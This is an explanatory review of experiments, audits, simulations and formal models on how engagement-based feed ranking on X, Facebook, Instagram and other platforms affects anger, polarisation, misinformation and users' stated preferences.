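Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. Their browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

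The table gives each difference in standard deviations of the ratings for chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. All the differences shown are statistically significant.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
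| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Some people may enjoy a political fight, so an angrier feed isn't proof that the algorithm is bad for users. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether they wanted to see such tweets. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

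### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to work out which tweets a feed based on stated preferences would show. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant said they wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the about twenty available, breaking ties at random.

Compared with engagement ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two rankings. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant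 while showing people more of what they already believe.

A small change to the rule avoided much of this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so how ties are broken strongly affects which tweets are selected. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The test was limited because half of the tweets in the pool had been picked for engagement, and there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

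Asking about tweets one at a time may also misrepresent what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged news feeds as a whole and considered whether the perspectives were balanced. Someone might say no to each opposing tweet and still want a few in the feed, and that preference can't be captured by scoring each tweet separately.

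*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a different kind of stated preference, the values participants wanted their X feeds to promote. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. Ranking posts by the chosen values produced an order that had no correlation with the engagement order, so X's ranking neither reflected nor systematically opposed what these people asked for.

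Platforms have much less data on stated preferences than on engagement, because people rarely answer surveys or tap "Show less". Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking and that this can improve retention. A more capable model could help users here, because one that learns well from sparse data would make it easier to rank by stated preferences, though the company would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

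### The values people hold and the posts they answer

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the mismatch comes from engagement itself. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and collected their algorithmic and chronological feeds. They used a language model to label the values in each post, then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed.

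The table shows how closely each person's ranking of the 19 values matched the values in different sets of posts. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
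| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly followed, liked and reposted what they agreed with, but the algorithm tended to amplify other values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of this, because people often reply to object, just as Facebook users commented to complain. X's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. A Democrat who keeps arguing with posts about strict immigration rules may therefore see more of them and argue more.

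The evidence for this loop is thin. The study covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which implies about 65 replies, split between Democrats and Republicans. The study measured correlations without changing anyone's feed, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A replication again found a negative match for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

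News coverage claimed more than the study did, as in Bonk's *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (2026). "Ragebait" means posts designed to provoke anger, but Epstein and colleagues measured values, and a post about tradition or obeying rules doesn't have to provoke anger. Milli's audit is more direct evidence that the algorithm favours angry posts.

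### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment to test whether reordering the feed changes how people feel after they close the app, which audits can't show. They first reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and the journal Science published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people because they support the other political side.

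The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, it sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight kinds of content, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began.

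In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more became 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues say that American society took about three years to change by this much, though the wide intervals mean the true effects could be much smaller. In surveys placed within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. The survey after the experiment found no lasting effect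 on emotions.

Surprisingly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. The added posts matched the readers' own politics, which may have made them more persuasive. The estimates may also be too imprecise to compare.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but demoting hostile posts could still reduce engagement. People reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension demoted hostile ones, against 0.74% in the control group, and the study was too small to show whether the difference was due to chance. If the drop was real, one of that size would matter a great deal to a company like Meta, which announced a 0.15% rise in sessions as a success.

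X's own ranking model stayed the same throughout. The researchers' new tool was a language model that could recognise hostile posts as they arrived, which let them target those posts directly. Earlier experiments mostly made cruder changes, such as restoring chronological order or showing people more posts from the other side.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called for similar studies on more platforms and over longer periods. A larger trial, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, had already begun collecting such data. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a contest with $60,000 in prize money, in which expert judges helped choose five ranking algorithms for testing. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the algorithms to participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit.

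Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* lists the five algorithms. One added factual news from ideologically diverse sources. Another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and a third replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties. The other two promoted "bridging" posts, which people across the political divide endorse, and one of these also removed toxic posts.

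The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports the results of randomly assigning 9,386 desktop users to one of the five algorithms or to a control group. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Participants also reported more negative experiences on social media.

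Active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, so the announcement's title fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. The effect on polarisation is very small, and it is an average over five algorithms that changed three platforms at once, so it can't be attributed to X or to any one algorithm. Still, an effect over six months is useful evidence that a change in ranking can matter beyond the first week.

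### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the feed that X itself provided. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

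Before the study, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. They compared chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
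|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

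The absence of an effect on affective polarisation is compatible with Piccardi's result, because Piccardi's extension targeted one kind of post and removed nearly all of it, while X's switch changed many things at once. The algorithmic feed had more political activists than the chronological feed and far fewer news organisations, but it also had more entertainment. The absence of an effect is also compatible with Milli's finding that individual tweets made people feel worse about the other side, because such reactions may fade quickly.

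### The role of newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the algorithm on and off to changes in whom people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts by accounts a person doesn't follow. Someone who comes across a conservative activist there may decide to follow them. If that person later turns the algorithm off, they will still follow the activist and see the activist's posts in their chronological feed.

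To check this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had turned the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The number who followed liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly. The researchers also examined what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

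This explanation is plausible, but the experiment turned the algorithm on and off for different people. Those who turned it off had long used the algorithmic feed, and those who turned it on had previously chosen to avoid it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire to control what one sees.

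If the explanation is right, a chronological feed does not show what people would have seen without an algorithm. The chronological feed in Milli's audit probably included posts from accounts that participants had discovered through Twitter's recommendations, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed would understate the algorithm's total influence.

### Why right-leaning accounts gained

In Gauthier's study, conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. This does not necessarily mean that X's code favoured conservatives. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Milli's data from February 2023 by account. Right-leaning accounts again gained more visibility from the algorithm, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating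 the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk, X's owner, had replied to them or reposted them.

Musk's own account gained the most, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179 in a sample of 376 participants balanced by party. If one political side posts more agitating content, an objective that rewards such posts could favour that side without any rule about politics. These findings are correlations, however, and Musk may have chosen to interact with accounts that were already rising.

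The tilt also varies between users. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi found that for 51 far-left participants, the algorithm made the far-left accounts they followed 22% more visible. In Gauthier's data, the algorithm also promoted activists more strongly to people who shared their party.

### Ordering rules and model strength

These experiments and audits show what happens when a different rule orders roughly the same pool of posts. The pool is the same in Milli's ranking by stated preference and in Piccardi's demotion of hostile posts. It differs somewhat in some other comparisons, because X's algorithm adds posts from accounts people don't follow and some experimental rankings brought in posts from elsewhere.

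Like Facebook's A/B tests, these experiments don't measure how writers would adapt to a new ranking, so demoting hostile posts for everyone could have a larger effect than it did in Piccardi's experiment.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to estimate such collective effects, though not changes in what people post. They fitted their model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts, reduced the separation between audiences and modestly lowered engagement. But they assumed that the recommender shows people what similar users have retweeted, which partly builds in the separation that a chronological feed then removes. In Efstratiou's study of real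 feeds, by contrast, chronological feeds were more likely than algorithmic ones to show participants the same accounts that others on their own side saw.

None of these studies compares a weaker ranking model with a stronger one under the same objective. Turning on X's algorithm introduces a model and an engagement objective together, so the result can't show how much of the effect depends on the model's accuracy. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about Epstein's study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that feeds drift further from what people care about as the algorithm gets "smarter", but Epstein and colleagues did not test this because they did not vary the model. A more accurate model might find more posts that provoke angry replies, but it could also better predict which posts someone would report or mark as "not interested", and X's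 formula penalises those.

Li and Gao's simulation had no human readers, and Meta and Kuaishou did not report effects on anger or polarisation when they tested larger models on real users. X could have measured such effects when it replaced its MaskNet with Phoenix, by running both models with identical weights for randomly chosen groups and then asking people how they felt about the other party and whether they wanted the posts they saw. Outside researchers can't run that comparison because they lack X's behavioural records.

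## Feeds without engagement ranking

Outside researchers can study feeds that have no ranking model. A chronological feed makes no predictions about its readers, so any harm that persists in one can't depend on how good the predictions are. A harm that shrinks is harder to interpret, because switching to chronological order removes the model, the engagement objective and any penalties for bad content at the same time.

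### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

A much larger test of chronological feeds than the one on X took place during the American election of 2020. That August, Meta invited adult users to take part through a notice at the top of their feeds. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, then randomly assigned volunteers either to keep the usual ranking or to get a chronological feed. The sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news release from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

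The volunteers were heavy users. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological group spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more on YouTube over the whole study.

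The table shows how the content of Facebook feeds changed. The first three chronological figures are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | +69% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | −10% |
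| Content from the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% | −10% |

On Instagram the changes in political and untrustworthy content were smaller, and uncivil content did not decrease.

The two largest changes fit what is known about Facebook's ranking in 2020. Its formula rewarded posts that drew comments, as quarrels do, but Facebook also demoted some low-quality news. A chronological feed does neither, and it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. A critic quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023) argued that thousands of users had joined huge groups before the experiment began, and that these groups would have flooded an unranked feed with potentially problematic posts.

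Companies can also remove engagement incentives and still rank the feed. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s Roles in the US 2020 Election?* describes earlier research in which removing such incentives reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation and graphic content. Another option is to keep the ranking but remove all reshared posts, which Guess and colleagues tested on Facebook in a companion experiment. Untrustworthy content fell by 31%, whereas the chronological feed had raised it by 69%, and time spent fell by only about 5%. However, people learned less of the news, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy than untrustworthy content.

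### The missing effect on polarisation

Neither experiment detectably changed affective polarisation. Cunningham (2023) points out in an essay that the effects were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, measured an average of about six weeks after the feeds changed. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. If the two scales are comparable, 0.03 standard deviations is about one year's growth at that rate, so an effect too small for these experiments to detect could still matter if it accumulated.

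Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, because they change one person's feed for a few weeks without changing the feeds of friends and family. Multiplying 0.03 by 20 gives 0.6, a little over half of the 40-year growth in polarisation. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of that growth. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

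Other factors might also explain why the chronological feed had no visible effect. It reduced incivility but added political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on. Switching ranking off also may not undo its earlier effects, because people may keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest for X.

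In another experiment from the same project, which Iyer also summarises, researchers paid a randomly chosen group of people $150 each to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election. Their affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. This suggests that no change to the feed could have had much effect in so short a time, so a null result from reordering it is weak evidence about ranking in particular.

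### Emergency measures during the experiment

Critics have also disputed the finding about untrustworthy sources. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed, which it called "break glass" measures, so the ranked feed used for comparison was not Facebook's usual one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset of news link views and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

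Some of the measures depended on prediction. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Under "proportional demotion", Facebook reduced a post's distribution in proportion to its classifier's confidence that the post was hate speech or incited violence, so a post rated 60% likely to incite violence would lose 60% of its distribution. To catch most such posts, Facebook also had to act on low-confidence ratings, which executives at first hesitated to do. A more accurate classifier would have let Facebook demote more of these posts and fewer harmless ones.

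As a rough estimate, if the measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed without them (2.6 / 0.76), instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then have been 28% higher than the ranked feed's share, instead of 69% higher. The real correction is uncertain because Meta has not published the dates of most of the measures, Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues, and a post-election surge in false claims could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

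Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that, in reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook used at the time. They noted that their paper had said a different ranking might have given different results, and maintained that their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed the measures widely.

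The criticism is mainly about what people saw. But if the measures made the ranked feed unusually clean, the experiment may have made a chronological feed look worse than it would against Facebook's ordinary ranking, possibly in its effect on attitudes as well.

### A simulated network with a crude recommender

Everyone in the 2020 experiment already had friends, groups and habits formed under Facebook's ranking. A simulated network can start from nothing. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 agents, users whose decisions come from a language model, mostly GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey, with an age, income, party, religion and interests, and a biography written by a language model.

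At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked an agent at random and showed it ten news headlines and a timeline of ten posts. The agent could write a post about the headlines, repost from the timeline or follow other users. Half of the timeline came from accounts the agent followed. For the other half, the program chose posts from accounts the agent did not follow, favouring those with many reposts. This is a very simple recommender, which predicts nothing about the individual reader.

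Three familiar problems appeared. Agents overwhelmingly followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index,

E–I = (ties across parties − ties within a party) / all ties

which averaged −0.84 over five runs, meaning that about 92% of ties were within a party. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Finally, more partisan users tended to have more followers, but this correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

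In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, half of each timeline consisted of posts picked for their popularity. Their conclusion that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation therefore goes too far. The simulation does suggest that the problems don't require a *capable* recommender, and that picking posts by their number of reposts is enough.

### Six changes to the simulation

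The researchers then tried six remedies in extreme forms, to see the most each could achieve. The first four in the table changed only the half of the timeline that came from accounts the user did not follow.

| Change | Inequality of attention | Share of ties within a party | Link between partisanship and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Much lower | No reduction | Stronger |
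| Favouring posts with few reposts | Somewhat lower | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favouring posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly higher | Down from 92% to 87% | Much weaker |
| Hiding follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hiding biographies | Slightly higher | Little change | Little change |

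Chronological order reduced inequality because it removed a feedback loop. Under the original rule, a post with many reposts appeared in more timelines, where it collected more reposts and brought its author new followers, who then saw and reposted the author's next post. Without that boost, the most popular account averaged 56 followers instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. So even a crude recommender can produce a lot of inequality. The agents' preference for their own party did not change, because it came from their choices of whom to follow.

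The reason chronological order strengthened the link between partisanship and influence is less obvious. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. The result could also be partly arithmetical, because a correlation depends on the size of an effect relative to all the other variation. Under the original rule, a few accounts became enormously popular, often through luck that compounded. If chronological order removes much of that variation, the same small partisan advantage can produce a higher correlation. The higher correlation is therefore weak evidence that a chronological feed gives extremists more influence.

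The only remedy that substantially weakened the link required software that could score posts for empathy and reasoning. Unlike a chronological feed, this remedy depends on some ability to interpret what posts say.

### How far to trust simulated users

The simulated users may reproduce stereotypes of partisans from the language model's training data. For example, an agent told that it is a conservative churchgoer from Texas might follow other conservatives because that fits the stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge this kind of bias and present their findings as a starting point, but they found the same basic patterns with two other language models.

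The rules of a simulation can also hide effects. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a fictional town's mayoral election. The study compared a chronological feed with two recommenders that matched posts to each agent's interests, and counted how many actions an active agent took per turn, such as posts, likes and replies.

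| Rule for agents | Chronological | General recommender | Recommender trained on Twitter data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 actions | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| At most 20 actions | 15.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Told to act realistically and reason first | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With a limit of 12, the feeds seemed to make no difference, because agents nearly always reached the limit. With a limit of 20, agents were significantly more active with the Twitter-trained recommender than with the chronological feed. But 16 actions in response to ten posts is implausible for a person, and when the researchers asked for realistic behaviour, the difference disappeared again. Running only one of these versions could have led to the wrong conclusion about recommenders.

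Larooij and Törnberg's design has a similar limitation. In their original simulation, agents wrote a post in 47% of turns and reposted in 53%, so practically every turn produced one or the other, and this total was just as fixed under chronological order. Simulated users could not get bored and close the app, whereas Facebook users did roughly that, and their time spent fell by a fifth. The simulation is therefore more informative about who gets attention than about how much people use a platform.

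The results also depend on the choice of language model. Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt another team's simulation of echo chambers, in which agents came to share their neighbours' beliefs. The correlation between an agent's beliefs and its neighbours' was 0.41 with GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 with a small Qwen model.

Few simulations vary the strength of the recommender. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, compared a neural network that learned from users' behaviour with a simple rule that matched topics. Their agents followed fixed equations instead of using a language model. Delaying recommendations changed how tightly knit the network became by 10% with the neural network and 9% with the simple rule. The paper contradicts itself about whether the delay made the network more or less tightly knit, so this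 result is only weak evidence that timing mattered more than the recommender's sophistication.

### WhatsApp

False rumours can do harm without a ranked feed, as they did on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. In 2018, mobs in India killed people after false rumours about child kidnappers circulated there. WhatsApp users receive messages from their contacts and groups, and a rumour spreads when they forward it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Reducing Exposure to Misinformation*, explains that the most viral material travels between chats almost anonymously, usually as images, video or audio that is easy to pass on.

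*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, tested the effect of multimedia content on WhatsApp before an election in Brazil by having some users avoid it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that these users' later recall of circulating false rumours fell by 0.38 standard deviations, and their recall of true headlines fell by less. They were no less likely to believe the false rumours, and their political polarisation did not change. As on Facebook, a large change in what people saw had no detectable effect on their attitudes within weeks. The experiment also shows that a simple feature of the deployment, the ease of sharing images and video, can expose people to many false rumours without any ranking model.

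In 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies*, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested treating WhatsApp as a control group for ranked platforms. He reasoned that WhatsApp had neither advertising nor a recommender system but still had bad outcomes, so perhaps advertising and recommenders were not the problem. Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies, agreed that WhatsApp did terrible harm, citing lynchings, but did not accept that this cleared the other platforms of blame.

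Wiblin's comparison is a sound argument against the claim that such harms require a recommender, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ranking adds to them. WhatsApp differs from Facebook in many other ways. Its messages are private and encrypted, which makes moderation harder, and they often come from people the reader knows and trusts. Any of these differences could make rumours more dangerous on WhatsApp and so hide a harmful effect of ranking on Facebook. Some of the forwarded material may also have first become popular on platforms with ranked feeds. To find out what a ranking model adds, researchers have to compare similar people using the same app with and without one. When Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook, the ranked feed held people's attention for longer and showed them more incivility, but less content from untrustworthy sources.

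## Formal models of a stronger optimiser and its users

Nobody outside the platforms has been able to strengthen a live ranking model, leave its objective alone and measure what happens to users. On paper, this is easy. Suppose a feed has one free slot and two candidates for it, a provocative clip and a tutorial. The clip is more engaging, but watching it leaves the user slightly worse off, a benefit of −1. The tutorial is worth +2. A ranker that is meant to maximise engagement should pick the clip, and a weak one does so 55% of the time. The average benefit is then

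0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2 = 0.35

A much better ranker picks the clip 95% of the time, and the user's average benefit falls to −0.85. The weak ranker did the user some good only because it made so many mistakes. If the ranker optimises for the user's benefit instead, the same improvement raises that average.

| Target | Ranker right 55% of the time | Ranker right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.35 | −0.85 |
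| User's benefit | 0.65 | 1.85 |

The example assumes that the two targets always conflict. If the more engaging item is instead also the better one in 80% of choices, with the same values at stake, the engagement ranker's average rises from 0.59 to 1.31 as it improves. Users therefore gain from the stronger model even though it has the wrong target, but a ranker aimed at their benefit would rise from 0.65 to 1.85. The loss from the wrong target grows from 0.06 to 0.54. It starts small because a ranker that is often wrong produces much the same feed whatever its target.

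### Impulsive and reflective choices

A real user can also stop watching, and may keep watching without wanting to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a person as two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and the model treats this self's preferences as what the person really wants. The platform in the model wants to maximise the user's benefit, but it sees only how long people stay and takes a longer visit as a sign of a happier user.

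Four quantities determine the outcome. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self gets hooked with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. Then

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

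expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the person wanted, and the second covers the time they stayed on because they were hooked. The table uses invented figures, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
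| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

An A/B test of visit length could not distinguish the second row from the third, although one change doubled the benefit and the other halved it. If the platform makes the content any more moreish than in the last row, the expected benefit turns negative and the reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the most engaging setting always leaves the user with no benefit.

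Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, the benefit to users peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and a visit lasts about six items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, when people watch nearly 20 items and get no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues do not vary how well the platform optimises, but this could matter in their model. A company that could find only modest improvements might raise p from 0 to 0.5 and leave its users better off, but with better models it would continue to 0.94.

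They also work out when the two targets conflict. If the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, then either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of lessons where one short video would have done. Conversely, suppose no content has a moreishness above α, and all of it has an average value within β of some figure v₀. Maximising engagement then costs the user at most

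2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected length of a visit with the most beneficial content. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, against a benefit of around 10.

A company can't observe p directly, but it can ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether satisfaction falls as visits get longer. The model also explains why the same deployment feature can affect different feeds differently. A reminder to take a break works like an item with low moreishness and low value. It can greatly shorten a visit to a very moreish feed, but hardly changes a visit to one that isn't moreish.

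The model's main weakness is its assumption that users correctly predict the overall benefit of opening the app and stay away when it is negative. It therefore can't represent someone who returns every day to an app that makes them worse off. It also leaves out habit formation, because past use doesn't change what the user wants later.

### A small loss of engagement for a large gain in benefit

Even when users have no inner conflict, engagement can be a poor guide because it shows that someone chose an item but not how much it was worth to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items per visit. Everyone moderately likes popular items. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to the small fraction p of users who love them, and −1 to everyone else, who mildly dislike them (this p is unrelated to moreishness). The platform can find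 out who loves niche items only by showing people something niche.

A platform that maximises engagement never looks for enthusiasts if they are rare enough. When it shows two popular items, users already choose one on about 84% of visits. Finding an enthusiast can raise that person's figure to 100% at most, which doesn't make up for the visits lost while searching. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by showing one item of each kind and returns to two popular items if the person's choices suggest they are not an enthusiast. The discount factor is the weight of the next visit relative to the current one, so a higher figure means a more patient platform.

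| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost nothing by searching, because the search is short and the platform can keep using what it learns. A longer planning horizon therefore reduces what the platform gives up by serving users well, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so. For any discount factor below 1, the engagement-maximising policy still leaves out niche items if enthusiasts are rare enough.

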